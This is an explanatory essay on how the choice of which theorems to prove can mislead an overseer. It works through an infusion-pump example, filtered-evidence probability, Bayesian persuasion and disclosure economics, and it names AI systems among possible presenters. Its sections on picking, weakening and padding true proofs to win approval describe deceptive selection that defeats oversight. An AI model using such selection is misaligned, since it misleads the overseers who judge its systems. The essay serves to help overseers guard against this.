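# How the choice of which theorems to prove can mislead, and how overseers can control it

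## What does a proof establish, and what does it leave open?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about a computer system. Engineers state a *property*, a precise statement that is either true or false of the system, such as "the pump never exceeds the maximum rate". They then prove that it holds in every possible run of the system, whereas tests check only some runs. The *specification* is the set of properties they set out to prove. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, circuit designs and medical-device control software this way.

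Someone must choose which properties to prove or which proofs to show, and the resulting set is the *agenda*. An agenda can mislead people even when every proof is valid. Suppose a manufacturer correctly proves seven reassuring facts about a pump but doesn't mention three serious faults. The hospital that buys the pump then forms a false belief about it. The manufacturer is the *presenter*, meaning the person, company or AI system that decides which proofs to show. The *overseer* is the person or body that must judge the system, and who can check proofs but may not be able to find them. An *unreported property* is one for which the presenter shows neither a proof nor a refutation.

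### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians mostly write proofs as arguments in prose and symbols, which other mathematicians read and either find convincing or don't. A formal proof is much stricter. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) describes it as a finite sequence of formulas in which each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. The last formula is the theorem. One such rule of inference, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

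A program can check a formal proof line by line, deciding whether each step obeys the rules, so checking takes no insight. But for sufficiently strong theories, Pelc notes, no mechanical method can decide whether a given formula has a proof. Proofs are attractive to an overseer because she can verify work that she could never have done herself. When she is given no proof of a property, however, she often cannot work out alone whether the property is false, whether it is true but hard to prove, or whether nobody tried to prove it.

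According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a tick beside a theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, means that the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A user can also print the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any gap left in the earlier proofs it depends on. The manual describes a stricter procedure for proofs from people who may be trying to cheat, and for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it puts in the same category. The overseer writes the statement herself in a trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through one or more checkers and confirms that it proves exactly her statement.

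Even then, the logic must be sound, the sandbox secure, and the checkers free of any bug that they all share. The statement in the trusted file must also mean what its readers think it means. A proof about a working machine also depends on the *trusted base*: the hardware, compiler, runtime and proof checker that the proof assumes are correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the machine-checked proofs of that operating-system kernel. They include that the hardware works correctly and that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. A fault in any of these can break a verified system even though every proof is still valid.

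The checker certifies only that a statement follows from given assumptions. Within that limit, the guarantee is very strong. The seL4 developers report on their website that since they completed the proof of functional correctness in 2009, nobody has found a defect of that kind in the verified code.

### Why a theorem survives new information and a verdict may not

Deduction is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), if a set of premises Σ entails a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ also entails φ. So if a proof's premises are true, its theorem is true, and no truth discovered later can make it false. Someone may discover that a premise was false, in which case the proof is still valid but no longer establishes that the theorem is true.

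Most reasoning outside mathematics is *defeasible*, which means that its premises give good support to the conclusion but can be true while the conclusion is false, and that new information can defeat the argument. For example, people who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion, even though what they were first told was true.

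People often draw defeasible conclusions from what a source leaves out. The same encyclopedia entry describes a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. The agent assumes that the database lists every flight. That assumption is reasonable for a timetable, because its compilers want passengers to know about the flights, but much less obviously reasonable for a list of proofs compiled by someone with a product to sell.

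The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises the work of the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two ways to defeat such an argument. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. Suppose an overseer has inferred from a set of proofs that a pump is safe. Her argument can be defeated in either way even though all the theorems remain true. A report that the pump overdosed a patient would rebut her conclusion. News that the manufacturer attempted forty proofs and published the seven that worked would undercut her inference, because she would have less reason to take the seven as typical of the rest, even though she had learned of no particular fault.

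### The theorem, the list and the verdict

A proof checker confirms that each theorem has been proved, but not that the list of theorems is well chosen or that it justifies a reader's conclusion that "this system is safe."

A theorem may cover less than the English sentence beside it. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) verified a controller for a pump that delivers pain relief and lets the patient press a button for an extra dose, or *bolus*. They worked from a model and safety requirements that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had provided. They used a model checker, a program that establishes a property by exploring the states a model can reach, without anyone writing out a derivation. One requirement is that the pump's power-on self-test take no longer than a set time, but the formula they verified is that the pump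 raises an alarm if the test takes longer. Another requirement forbids normal bolus doses while the pump is raising an alarm, but the formula printed beside it mentions only the alarm for an unknown drug.

One requirement is that an alarm sound when the reservoir runs low. Kim and colleagues left the component that calculates the remaining volume out of their model, so they proved instead that the alarm sounds if an infusion is in progress and a flag set by that component is up. If the volume calculation is wrong, the flag can stay down and the alarm silent while the reservoir runs low, and the theorem is still true. They disclose that they restated the requirement, which lets a careful reader notice the gap. The seL4 documentation includes a general warning that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

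The FDA had 97 requirements for the pump. Kim and colleagues formalised and verified 20 of them. Another 23 needed detail that the model lacked, 31 could not be formalised but could be validated on the finished device, and 23 were too vague or concerned the pump's surroundings. The paper gives all these numbers. A brochure that reported the 20 successes without the total would contain no false statement, but its readers could not tell that 77 requirements remained unverified.

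Calling a system safe claims more than the list of proved properties establishes, because the claim also covers behaviour that no property mentions. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out that verification shows a design to be correct only with respect to its specification, so an error escapes if the specification does not capture the relevant behaviour. They add that the designer often writes the specification, so behaviour the designer overlooked is likely to be missing from it too. Such gaps can therefore be expected even from honest people. Verification tools do little to correct this, because most report only that a check succeeded, whereas a failed check usually comes with a counterexample for the engineer to study.

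### A pump with ten properties

An infusion pump is a convenient example because its failures are easy to picture and its software is too large to judge by reading. A modern pump's software may exceed 100,000 lines, according to the FDA. Manufacturers recalled infusion pumps 87 times between 2005 and 2009 to address safety problems, according to a poster by Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2012) about their study.

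A simplified controller might have exactly ten properties that matter. They fall into two classes that computer scientists treat separately. A *safety property* holds if something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if something good eventually happens.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such runs. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. The two definitions are then:

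- *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*.

Testing can expose a false safety property but can never, by itself, refute a liveness property. Suppose a pump must never exceed a maximum rate, which is a safety property. A recording of the pump exceeding that rate refutes the property, whatever the pump does afterward. If the pump must also "eventually" sound an alarm, which is a liveness property, no recording without an alarm can refute it, however long, because the alarm might still come.

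Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the pump delivers exactly the prescribed volume" splits into "it never delivers more" and "it eventually delivers all of it". To prove this for any property *P*, let *C* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* be the set of all runs that are either in *P* or outside *C*. Then *L* is a liveness property, and the runs in both *C* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. An agenda that contains only safety properties can therefore omit the liveness requirement in what people meant.

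The table lists the ten properties, several of them adapted from the FDA's requirements. Its last two columns cover a flawed pump and a pump that passes its self-test and then does nothing.

| Property | Kind | Flawed pump | Pump that never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow never exceeds the maximum rate | Safety | Holds | Holds |
| The pump never gives a bolus during its self-test | Safety | Holds | Holds |
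| The pump never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding | Safety | Fails | Holds |
| The pump never starts an infusion beyond the hard limits for the drug | Safety | Holds | Holds |
| The motor never runs while the reservoir door is open | Safety | Holds | Holds |
| The motor never runs while a sensor reports a blocked line | Safety | Fails | Holds |
| If the reservoir empties during an infusion, an alarm eventually sounds | Liveness | Fails | Holds |
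| If an infusion stays paused too long, an alert eventually sounds | Liveness | Holds | Holds |
| The self-test eventually ends | Liveness | Holds | Holds |
| If a nurse starts a valid infusion and no fault or person intervenes, the drug eventually flows | Liveness | Holds | Fails |

A sound controller satisfies all ten. The flawed one satisfies seven, and the three failures could each hurt somebody.

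The pump that never runs satisfies every safety property in the table, for the simple reason that it never does anything. The lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties* give this as the reason for having liveness properties in the first place. (The claim needs one qualification. "The drug flows within ten seconds of the start command" is also a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because after eleven dry seconds nothing can repair the run, and an idle pump violates it. Idleness satisfies only those safety properties that set no deadline for action.)

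The idle pump also satisfies three of the four liveness properties. It passes its self-test, so the test ends. No infusion ever starts, so none empties the reservoir or stays paused, and the two alarm properties, which cover those situations, hold. Chockler and colleagues call this *vacuous* satisfaction. Their example is "every request is eventually granted", which is true of a design in which nobody sends a request. The idle pump thus satisfies nine of the ten properties and the flawed pump seven, so ranking the pumps by number of theorems would favor the one that delivers no medicine.

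The presenter knows which of the ten properties hold and proves only those. For the flawed pump she shows seven proofs. They cover the maximum rate, the self-test, the drug limits, the reservoir door, the pause alert and the start of the infusion, so the file looks thorough. For a sound pump she could show ten, but proofs take work, and she might stop after the same seven. Then the overseer receives identical files for a good pump and a dangerous one, and the checker accepts every proof in both. How much the file should raise the overseer's confidence depends on how the presenter chose the proofs, and working it out takes a short probability calculation.

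The overseer needs to know what she can infer from a list of proofs that somebody else selected, including from its gaps, and how she can gain a say in which properties come up. She could expose the flaw in the pump by requesting a proof that it never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding. The presenter could not comply, because the property is false. But the overseer would have to think of that property first, and nothing in the seven proofs would prompt her to.

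## How can a list of true theorems support a false conclusion?

The overseer in the pump example has valid proofs of seven properties and nothing about the other three. Suppose she concludes that the pump is probably safe. Written out, her reasoning is:

1. The pump has every property on the list.
2. If the pump had serious faults, a list like this would probably include a property that the pump lacks.
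3. The list includes no such property.
4. So the pump probably has no serious faults.

The proof checker confirms premise 1, and premise 3 follows from it. The mistake is in premise 2, which treats the list as a fair sample of the properties that matter. That would be reasonable if someone had written the list before finding out which properties the pump has. But nobody can give a valid proof of a false statement, so a file that contains only proofs leaves out every property the pump lacks, however bad the pump is.

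### Five properties, drawn or chosen

To see how much the mistake matters, suppose the pump is either sound, with all ten properties, or flawed, with only seven, and the overseer initially thinks these equally likely. Suppose also that the presenter can prove any property the pump has. The overseer then sees valid proofs of five properties.

In one version of the story, the overseer wrote the ten properties on slips of paper, drew five from a hat and asked for proofs of those. A sound pump is certain to pass. A flawed pump passes only if it has all five properties drawn. There are 252 ways to draw five slips from ten, and 21 ways to draw five from the seven that are true of the flawed pump, so it passes with probability 21/252, or 1/12. By Bayes's rule, the overseer multiplies her starting odds of 1:1 by the ratio of the two probabilities, which gives odds of 12:1 in favor of the sound pump,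 or a probability of 12/13 (about 92%).

In the other version, the presenter picks the five. Even a flawed pump has seven true properties for her to pick from, so the overseer would see five valid proofs either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 1/2, even if the file contains the same five theorems and proofs as in the first version.

Overseers often don't know how the presenter chose. They can still do the calculation by averaging over the possibilities:

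| How the overseer thinks the five came up | Chance of five proofs if sound | Chance if flawed | Her confidence that the pump is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a random draw | 1 | 1/12 | 92% |
| 90% likely a random draw, 10% likely the presenter's pick | 1 | 7/40 | 85% |
| Equally likely to be either | 1 | 13/24 | 65% |
| Certainly the presenter's pick | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even the 10% suspicion limits how confident the overseer can become. Suppose a pump has thousands of properties, and a presenter shows proofs of hundreds of them. If the draw was random, a flawed pump would almost never pass. But there is still a 10% chance that the presenter picked the properties, and then a flawed pump passes every time, provided that it has enough true properties to fill the list. So the overseer's odds that the pump is sound can never rise above 10:1, or about 91%, however many proofs she sees. To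 become more confident, she would need to learn more about how the presenter chose the properties.

### "This is true" and "I was shown this"

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave out any fact. He truthfully says that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the box has enough features to choose from, and the buyer treats each fact he mentions as though she had come across it herself, he can make her believe whatever he wants. Yudkowsky's answer is that she should instead update on the fact that someone who selects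 facts this way chose to mention these.

Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, worked out how large the difference can be. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, which gives odds of 8:1, or a probability of 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1:16, or a probability of about 0.06.

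Davis points out that a listener who knows the reporter's rule gets the right answer in both cases, while one who is mistaken about the rule is misled. Davis concludes that blatant cherry-picking is the best kind, because listeners can allow for it. A pump manufacturer would do this by writing "We show only the properties we managed to prove" at the top of the file. The overseer would learn less than from a random draw, but she would know to keep her estimate at 50%.

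The same mistake explains why people find the Monty Hall puzzle confusing. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers her the chance to switch to door 3. Yudkowsky notes that the right choice depends on the host's rule, even though she sees the same empty door whichever rule he follows. If he always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, she should switch. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when her first pick was right, she should stay.

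*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives the exact condition under which "this is true" and "I was told this" lead to the same belief. The condition, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*, is that the listener is equally likely to hear the statement in every possible situation in which it is true. The paper shows that this condition holds rather rarely.

In the pump example, the overseer doesn't know which three of the ten properties a flawed pump lacks, so there are 120 possible trios. Five particular properties all hold in a flawed pump only if its three faults are among the other five, which is the case for 10 of the 120 trios, or 1/12 again. So if she updates only on the fact that these five properties hold, she always gets a probability of 12/13 that the pump isn't flawed.

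With a random draw, this is correct. The hat produces any particular set of five with probability 1/252, whichever pump it is, so the condition holds. Now suppose the presenter picks five of the true properties, with no preference among them. She has 252 sets to pick from if the pump is sound and only 21 if it is flawed, so she shows this particular set with probability 1/252 for a sound pump and 1/21 for a flawed pump that has all five. The overseer is twelve times as likely to see these five with that flawed pump as with a sound one, which exactly cancels the twelve-to-one evidence in favor of the sound pump.

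The condition can fail even when everyone is honest and has no interest in the outcome. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and announces either that it shows four or less or that it shows three or more, choosing at random if both are true. After the announcement "four or less", the probability of a three or a four is one-third, not one-half as a listener might think, because a one or a two always produces this announcement and a three or a four produces it only half the time. In this example, no rule for choosing between the announcements would satisfy the condition.

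An overseer who doesn't know how the presenter chose the theorems can't settle on a single probability that the pump is sound. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* analyses Monty Hall without assuming which door the host prefers when he has a choice. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2. If he always opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 1, the prize must be behind door 3. If he always opens door 2 in that case, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. Her first pick is therefore right with a probability between zero and one-half, so switching is at least as good as staying whatever his preference. The overseer has no decision that is best in every case, because the probability that the pump is sound after five proofs can be 92% if they were drawn at random, 50% if the presenter picked them, or zero if she would have shown all ten for a sound pump.

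None of this justifies ignoring evidence just because it comes from an interested party. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss arguments one dislikes. The box still has a blue stamp, and the pump still has the five properties. An overseer who had worried that the pump lacked one of those properties can stop worrying about it.

### Why reporting every attempt is not enough

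Requiring the presenter to report every property she tries to prove, including the failures, would stop her from trying forty and publishing seven. She would still choose which properties to try, and that choice can be enough to get unsafe systems approved.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how a true report can support a false conclusion, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and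 that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

The example carries over to proofs. Suppose that 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and that the overseer approves a system when at least 50% confident that it is safe. The presenter doesn't know which systems are safe either. She names one property in advance, tries to prove or refute it for each system, and reports every result. All 30 safe systems have the property, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems with the property are safe, so the overseer is exactly 50% confident in each and approves all 60. The overseer rejects the other 40, all of which are unsafe.

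The fraction 3/7 comes from the overseer's threshold. If a fraction *x* of unsafe systems have the property, her confidence in a system that has it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*). This is at least one-half as long as 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3, so *x* can be at most 3/7. The presenter wants as many approvals as possible and goes right up to the limit. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when she is exactly indifferent. If she didn't, the prosecutor could go very slightly under 3/7 and do almost as well.)

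The overseer correctly believes that half of the systems she approves are safe, but the proofs don't make her decisions more accurate overall. Without them, she would have rejected all 100 systems and been right about 70. With them, she is right about the 40 she rejects and 30 of the 60 she approves, which is 70 again. The presenter, meanwhile, gets 60 approvals instead of none. If the overseer could have chosen a property that all the safe systems and no others have, she would have approved only those 30 and been right every time.

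The overseer can limit the damage by requiring more confidence. If she requires 90% instead of 50%, the presenter can get at most about 33 systems approved, of which about three are unsafe. In general, the largest share the presenter can get approved is 30% divided by the required confidence, as long as she requires more than 30%.

The presenter also gains because approval is a yes-or-no decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that Bayes's rule restricts only the average of the judge's final beliefs, which must equal her initial belief. In the example, the overseer ends up with 50% confidence in 60% of the systems and zero confidence in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. If she instead licensed each system for a number of hospitals proportional to her confidence in it, the average number of licenses would be the same whatever property the presenter tried to prove, so the presenter would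 gain nothing by choosing the property strategically.

The presenter also faces practical obstacles. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the prosecutor pick any investigation he can describe, whereas a presenter must find a real property shared by all safe systems and the right share of unsafe ones. She must also know how common safe systems are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge's threshold is 50%, the true share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A presenter with the same uncertainty could easily choose a property that too many unsafe systems have. If she assumes that 30% of systems are safe when choosing the property, but the overseer knows that only 20% are, a successful proof raises the overseer's confidence to only about 37%, and the overseer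 approves nothing.

### Can anyone bias an inquiry on purpose?

Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* argues that nobody can intentionally bias their own inquiry, which sounds like the opposite of the prosecutor's result. In Salow's example, a man wants to believe that his colleagues like him, so he talks mainly to the people most likely to think well of him. Salow calls an inquiry biased toward a claim if the inquirer can expect it, on average, to increase how strongly his evidence supports the claim. The average weights the size of each possible gain or loss in support by its probability.

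The man's plan fails because he expected these people to praise him. Their praise is therefore weak evidence, and anything less is strong evidence the other way. Salow compares him to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. She should keep an open mind even if the case sounds compelling, because she knew the prosecution would bring up only incriminating facts. The case should move her only if it is stronger or weaker than she expected. Salow says the same about reading a creationist book to lose faith in evolution. A reader who expects some facts that are awkward for evolution has already allowed for them, and if they turn out less awkward than expected, the book supports evolution.

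This is compatible with what Kamenica and Gentzkow found. The overseer's confidence rises by 20 percentage points in 60% of cases and falls by 30 points in 40% of cases, so the average change is zero and the prosecutor's investigation is unbiased by Salow's definition. Salow also describes an inquirer who cares only about getting his evidence for a claim above 90%, so he keeps looking until it gets there and then stops. This makes him more likely to get what he wants, but Salow notes that his inquiry may still be unbiased.

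Bayesian updating gives an overseer some protection. If she knows how the evidence reaches her, a presenter can't shift her beliefs in a chosen direction on average. But the presenter can still arrange for her confidence to end up just above her decision threshold in more cases. The protection also disappears if she is wrong about how the presenter chose the evidence. An overseer who thinks the five pump properties were chosen at random, when the presenter picked them deliberately, goes from 50% to 92% confidence that the pump is sound every time, even when it is flawed.

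Salow's proof also has premises that one could reject. It relies on what he calls the access principle, that a person's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. Some philosophers deny this, and Salow admits that accepting it is a radical step. The proof also assumes that the inquirer sees every logical consequence of what she knows, so he leaves open whether people can bias "armchair inquiry", in which they collect no new evidence and only work out what their existing evidence supports. An overseer who already has the pump's code and reads proofs about it is doing armchair inquiry.

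### Does an ideal reasoner learn anything from a theorem?

Philosophers call a reasoner *logically omniscient* if she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. She would know every property of the pump's software once she had read the code, so a selection of theorems could neither mislead nor inform her. Standard probability theory makes the same assumption, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows from a certainty. One might therefore object that the calculation with the ten properties is confused, because the code settles whether the pump is sound, and so a rational overseer's confidence should be zero or one, not 50%.

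The objection doesn't apply to an overseer who lacks the code. A hospital usually buys a pump without seeing its software, so a theorem about that software gives the hospital new information, just as the result of a coin flip would. Even an ideal reasoner without the code would learn from the theorem and would have to ask how the manufacturer chose it.

The objection has more force against an overseer who does have the code, such as a regulator. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives the best reply. He starts from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests two wrong lengths for the side before agreeing that the diagonal of the original square will work. Socrates argues that the boy had this knowledge all along. Parikh finds this unsatisfying,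 since Socrates had to lead the boy through the deduction to change his state of mind. Parikh also mentions Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, but nobody knows whether it is true.

Parikh identifies beliefs by people's choices, including the bets they accept and the sentences they agree with. These beliefs can change when someone observes an event, hears a sentence or makes a deduction, and a deduction needs no outside input. He calls a person's beliefs *incomplete* if she fails to endorse something that follows from what she endorses, and *incoherent* if she denies it.

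The regulator has read the flawed pump's code and accepts that it is the code, but she hasn't noticed that the pump can give a bolus while an alarm is sounding, so her beliefs are incomplete. The presenter shows her seven true theorems, each of which fills a gap in her beliefs, and she concludes that the pump has no serious faults. She now denies something that follows from the code, so her beliefs are incoherent and she is worse off than before.

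If the regulator is to assign 50% to a question that the code already settles, she needs a way to assign probabilities to logical facts she hasn't worked out, and the ordinary rules of probability don't supply one. The 12/13 is therefore better justified for the hospital than for the regulator. For a reasoner who is still working out the logical facts, even the order in which she sees the theorems may matter.

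### Omission, weaker theorems and padding

Leaving out a property is the simplest way to make a list of true theorems misleading, and the hardest to detect, because the remaining proofs may contain no sign of what is missing.

A presenter can also prove something weaker than what the reader wants. One property is weaker than another if every system with the stronger property also has the weaker one, but some systems have only the weaker one. For example, Kim and colleagues' bolus formula covers only one kind of alarm. A careful reader can catch this from the file alone by comparing the formula with the English sentence, but she can't catch an omission this way because there is nothing to compare.

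Weakening is also a practical way to carry out the prosecutor's plan. Suppose the presenter starts with a property that all 30 safe systems have and no unsafe system has. Each exception she adds to the statement may let some unsafe systems pass, and the safe systems still pass. She can stop when about 30 of the 70 unsafe systems have the weakened property.

But a weak theorem can backfire if the reader knows that the presenter is showing her best. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as data points scattered around an average. A point below the reader's estimate of the average should lower that estimate if she sees all the points, but it can be a reason to raise the estimate if someone is censoring them. Similarly, if the best result a manufacturer presents is a proof that its pump never exceeds *twice* the maximum rate, an engineer will wonder why it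 didn't prove that the pump stays below the maximum. She may reasonably end up less confident in the pump than before she read the proof.

*Padding* means adding theorems that contribute nothing, either because they follow from others on the list or because they are true of any pump. For example, "the flow never exceeds 100 milliliters an hour" implies that the flow never exceeds 101, 102, or any higher number. Adding these theorems shouldn't change a careful overseer's confidence, but it will impress a reader who goes by the number of theorems. In the comments below Yudkowsky's essay, one reader imagines a clever arguer who has to make a fixed number of points and can easily reach that number with "filler".

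Padding matters because the number of proofs is sometimes informative. The flawed pump has only seven of the ten properties, so proofs of eight of them would rule it out, even if the presenter chose which eight to prove. But if one of eight theorems follows from the other seven, all eight could be true of the flawed pump. Before counting, the overseer has to remove every theorem she could have derived from the others.

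### When the choice does no harm

Sometimes it makes no difference how the presenter chose. The clearest case is when the theorems on the list logically imply what the overseer wants to know. Suppose that a hospital wants to be sure that the pump never delivers more than 5 milliliters of a drug in an hour. The manufacturer proves that the continuous infusion never delivers more than 4 milliliters in any hour, that the boluses never add more than 1, and that the pump delivers the drug in no other way. The hospital has its answer. The manufacturer may have picked these theorems for the worst of motives, but a pump that breaks the limit can't have all three properties, so no method of choosing could have produced this list for such a pump. (The usual assumptions behind any proof still apply.)

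Selection is also harmless if the decision depends only on the properties on the list. A technician choosing tubing for the pump may need to know only the maximum flow rate. If the file contains a proof of that rate, she can ignore what the manufacturer left out, because it wouldn't change which tubing she buys.

Whether the choice of theorems does harm therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. The technician can rely on the seven proofs about the flawed pump, but they are dangerous for the committee that must decide whether to connect the pump to patients. The committee could try to put itself in the technician's position by asking for theorems that together imply the pump is safe, but it would first have to write down everything that "safe" includes.

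## What should an overseer conclude when a property is not mentioned?

The flawed pump's file contains proofs of seven properties and nothing about the other three. An overseer who has the full list of ten can see which three are missing. She might treat each gap as an admission that the property is false, or she might draw no conclusion from it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the same problem for a buyer whose seller could prove how good a product is but doesn't. They found that in the simplest case, the buyer should assume the worst.

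### How silence reveals the worst

Suppose pumps come in five equally common levels of dosing accuracy, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A manufacturer knows her pump's level and can prove it for free. A hospital can check the proof but can't measure accuracy itself, and it pays $1,000 times the level it expects the pump to have. If it knows nothing about a pump, it expects the average level, 3, and pays $3,000.

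The manufacturer of a level 5 pump gets $3,000 if she stays silent and $5,000 if she proves the level, so she proves it. Hospitals then realize that a silent manufacturer can't have a level 5 pump. The average level among the silent ones is now 2.5, so hospitals pay them only $2,500, and the manufacturer of a level 4 pump has even more reason to speak up. The argument continues down the scale:

| Levels of the pumps without a proof | Price of a pump without a proof | Level with most to gain from a proof |
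|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3,000 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | $2,500 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | $2,000 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1,500 | 2 |
| 1 | $1,000 | None |

Economists call this *unraveling*. It doesn't have to happen in rounds, because everyone can work it out in advance. Whenever silent manufacturers have pumps of different levels, the best of those pumps is better than their average, so its manufacturer would earn more by proving its level. The only stable outcome is that every manufacturer with a pump above level 1 shows a proof, and silence means a pump is level 1. This holds even if some levels are much more common than others.

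*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each make a version of this argument. Milgrom describes a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavorable data. The salesman then can't do better than to report everything.

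A property that is either true or false is like a scale with two levels. If the argument applied to the ten pump properties, the overseer could conclude from the seven proofs that the pump lacks the other three. A manufacturer whose pump had all ten properties would prove them all, because she would know that the overseer would take a missing proof to mean a fault.

An overseer can conclude that an unmentioned property is false only if she can verify the presenter's claims and producing proofs takes the presenter no effort or resources. She must also know which properties the presenter could have proved if they were true, and that the presenter would then actually have had the proofs. Formal proofs meet the first condition better than almost any other evidence because a program can check them, but the other conditions often fail.

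### Proofs that cost money

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) studied sellers who must pay to disclose what they know. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), they found that these sellers withhold information that is worse than some threshold.

Suppose that proving a pump's level costs $1,500 for each pump sold, and that the manufacturers of levels 1 to 3 stay silent. Hospitals pay $2,000 for a pump without a proof. The manufacturer of a level 4 pump would have $2,500 left after paying for a proof, so she buys one. The manufacturer of a level 3 pump would have only $1,500 left, so she doesn't. A hospital that assumed the worst about every silent manufacturer would now be wrong about two out of three.

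A small disclosure cost needn't change the outcome. If a proof costs $500, the manufacturer of a level 2 pump keeps $1,500 after paying for it, more than the $1,000 she would get if hospitals took her pump for level 1. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that buyers can correctly infer the worst from silence as long as no seller would rather be taken for the worst than pay to disclose. Even then, the paper notes, there may be other stable outcomes in which some sellers stay silent, so a low cost makes full unraveling possible but doesn't guarantee it.

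The cost matters more when neighboring levels are worth almost the same. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* considers sellers who can pay to certify how recent their data are. Under its assumptions, the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as data get older, so any cost at all prevents full disclosure. Sellers with fresh data certify them, and sellers with old enough data don't. A pump manufacturer might pay to prove that the dosing error is below 2% instead of 10%, but probably not to prove that it is below 9.9%.

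An overseer therefore has to consider how much work each missing proof would have taken. If an engineer could have proved a property in an afternoon, and the sale of the pump depends on it, the absence of a proof is suspicious. If the proof would have taken a team a year, even a manufacturer with a good pump might have decided against it.

### Presenters who may have no proof

Silence is also harder to interpret if the presenter may have nothing to show. Dye (1985) pointed out that a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller has any information can't tell if the seller's silence means bad news or no news.

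In the five-level example with free proofs, suppose that only half of the manufacturers have a proof of their pump's level, and that having one doesn't depend on the level. Those without a proof have to stay silent, and their pumps are level 3 on average. Manufacturers who could prove level 1 or 2 can now hide among them. The average level of all the silent manufacturers' pumps is then about 2.57, so a hospital pays about $2,570 for a pump without a proof. That is more than a level 2 manufacturer could get by proving her level, but less than a level 3 manufacturer could get, so manufacturers with proofs of levels 3 to 5 disclose them and those with proofs of levels 1 and 2 don't.

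If nine in ten manufacturers have a proof, hospitals pay only about $1,710 for a pump sold without one. At that price, even manufacturers with level 2 pumps disclose their proofs, and only those with level 1 pumps hide theirs. Jung and Kwon (1988) proved the general result that sellers disclose more when buyers think they are more likely to be informed.

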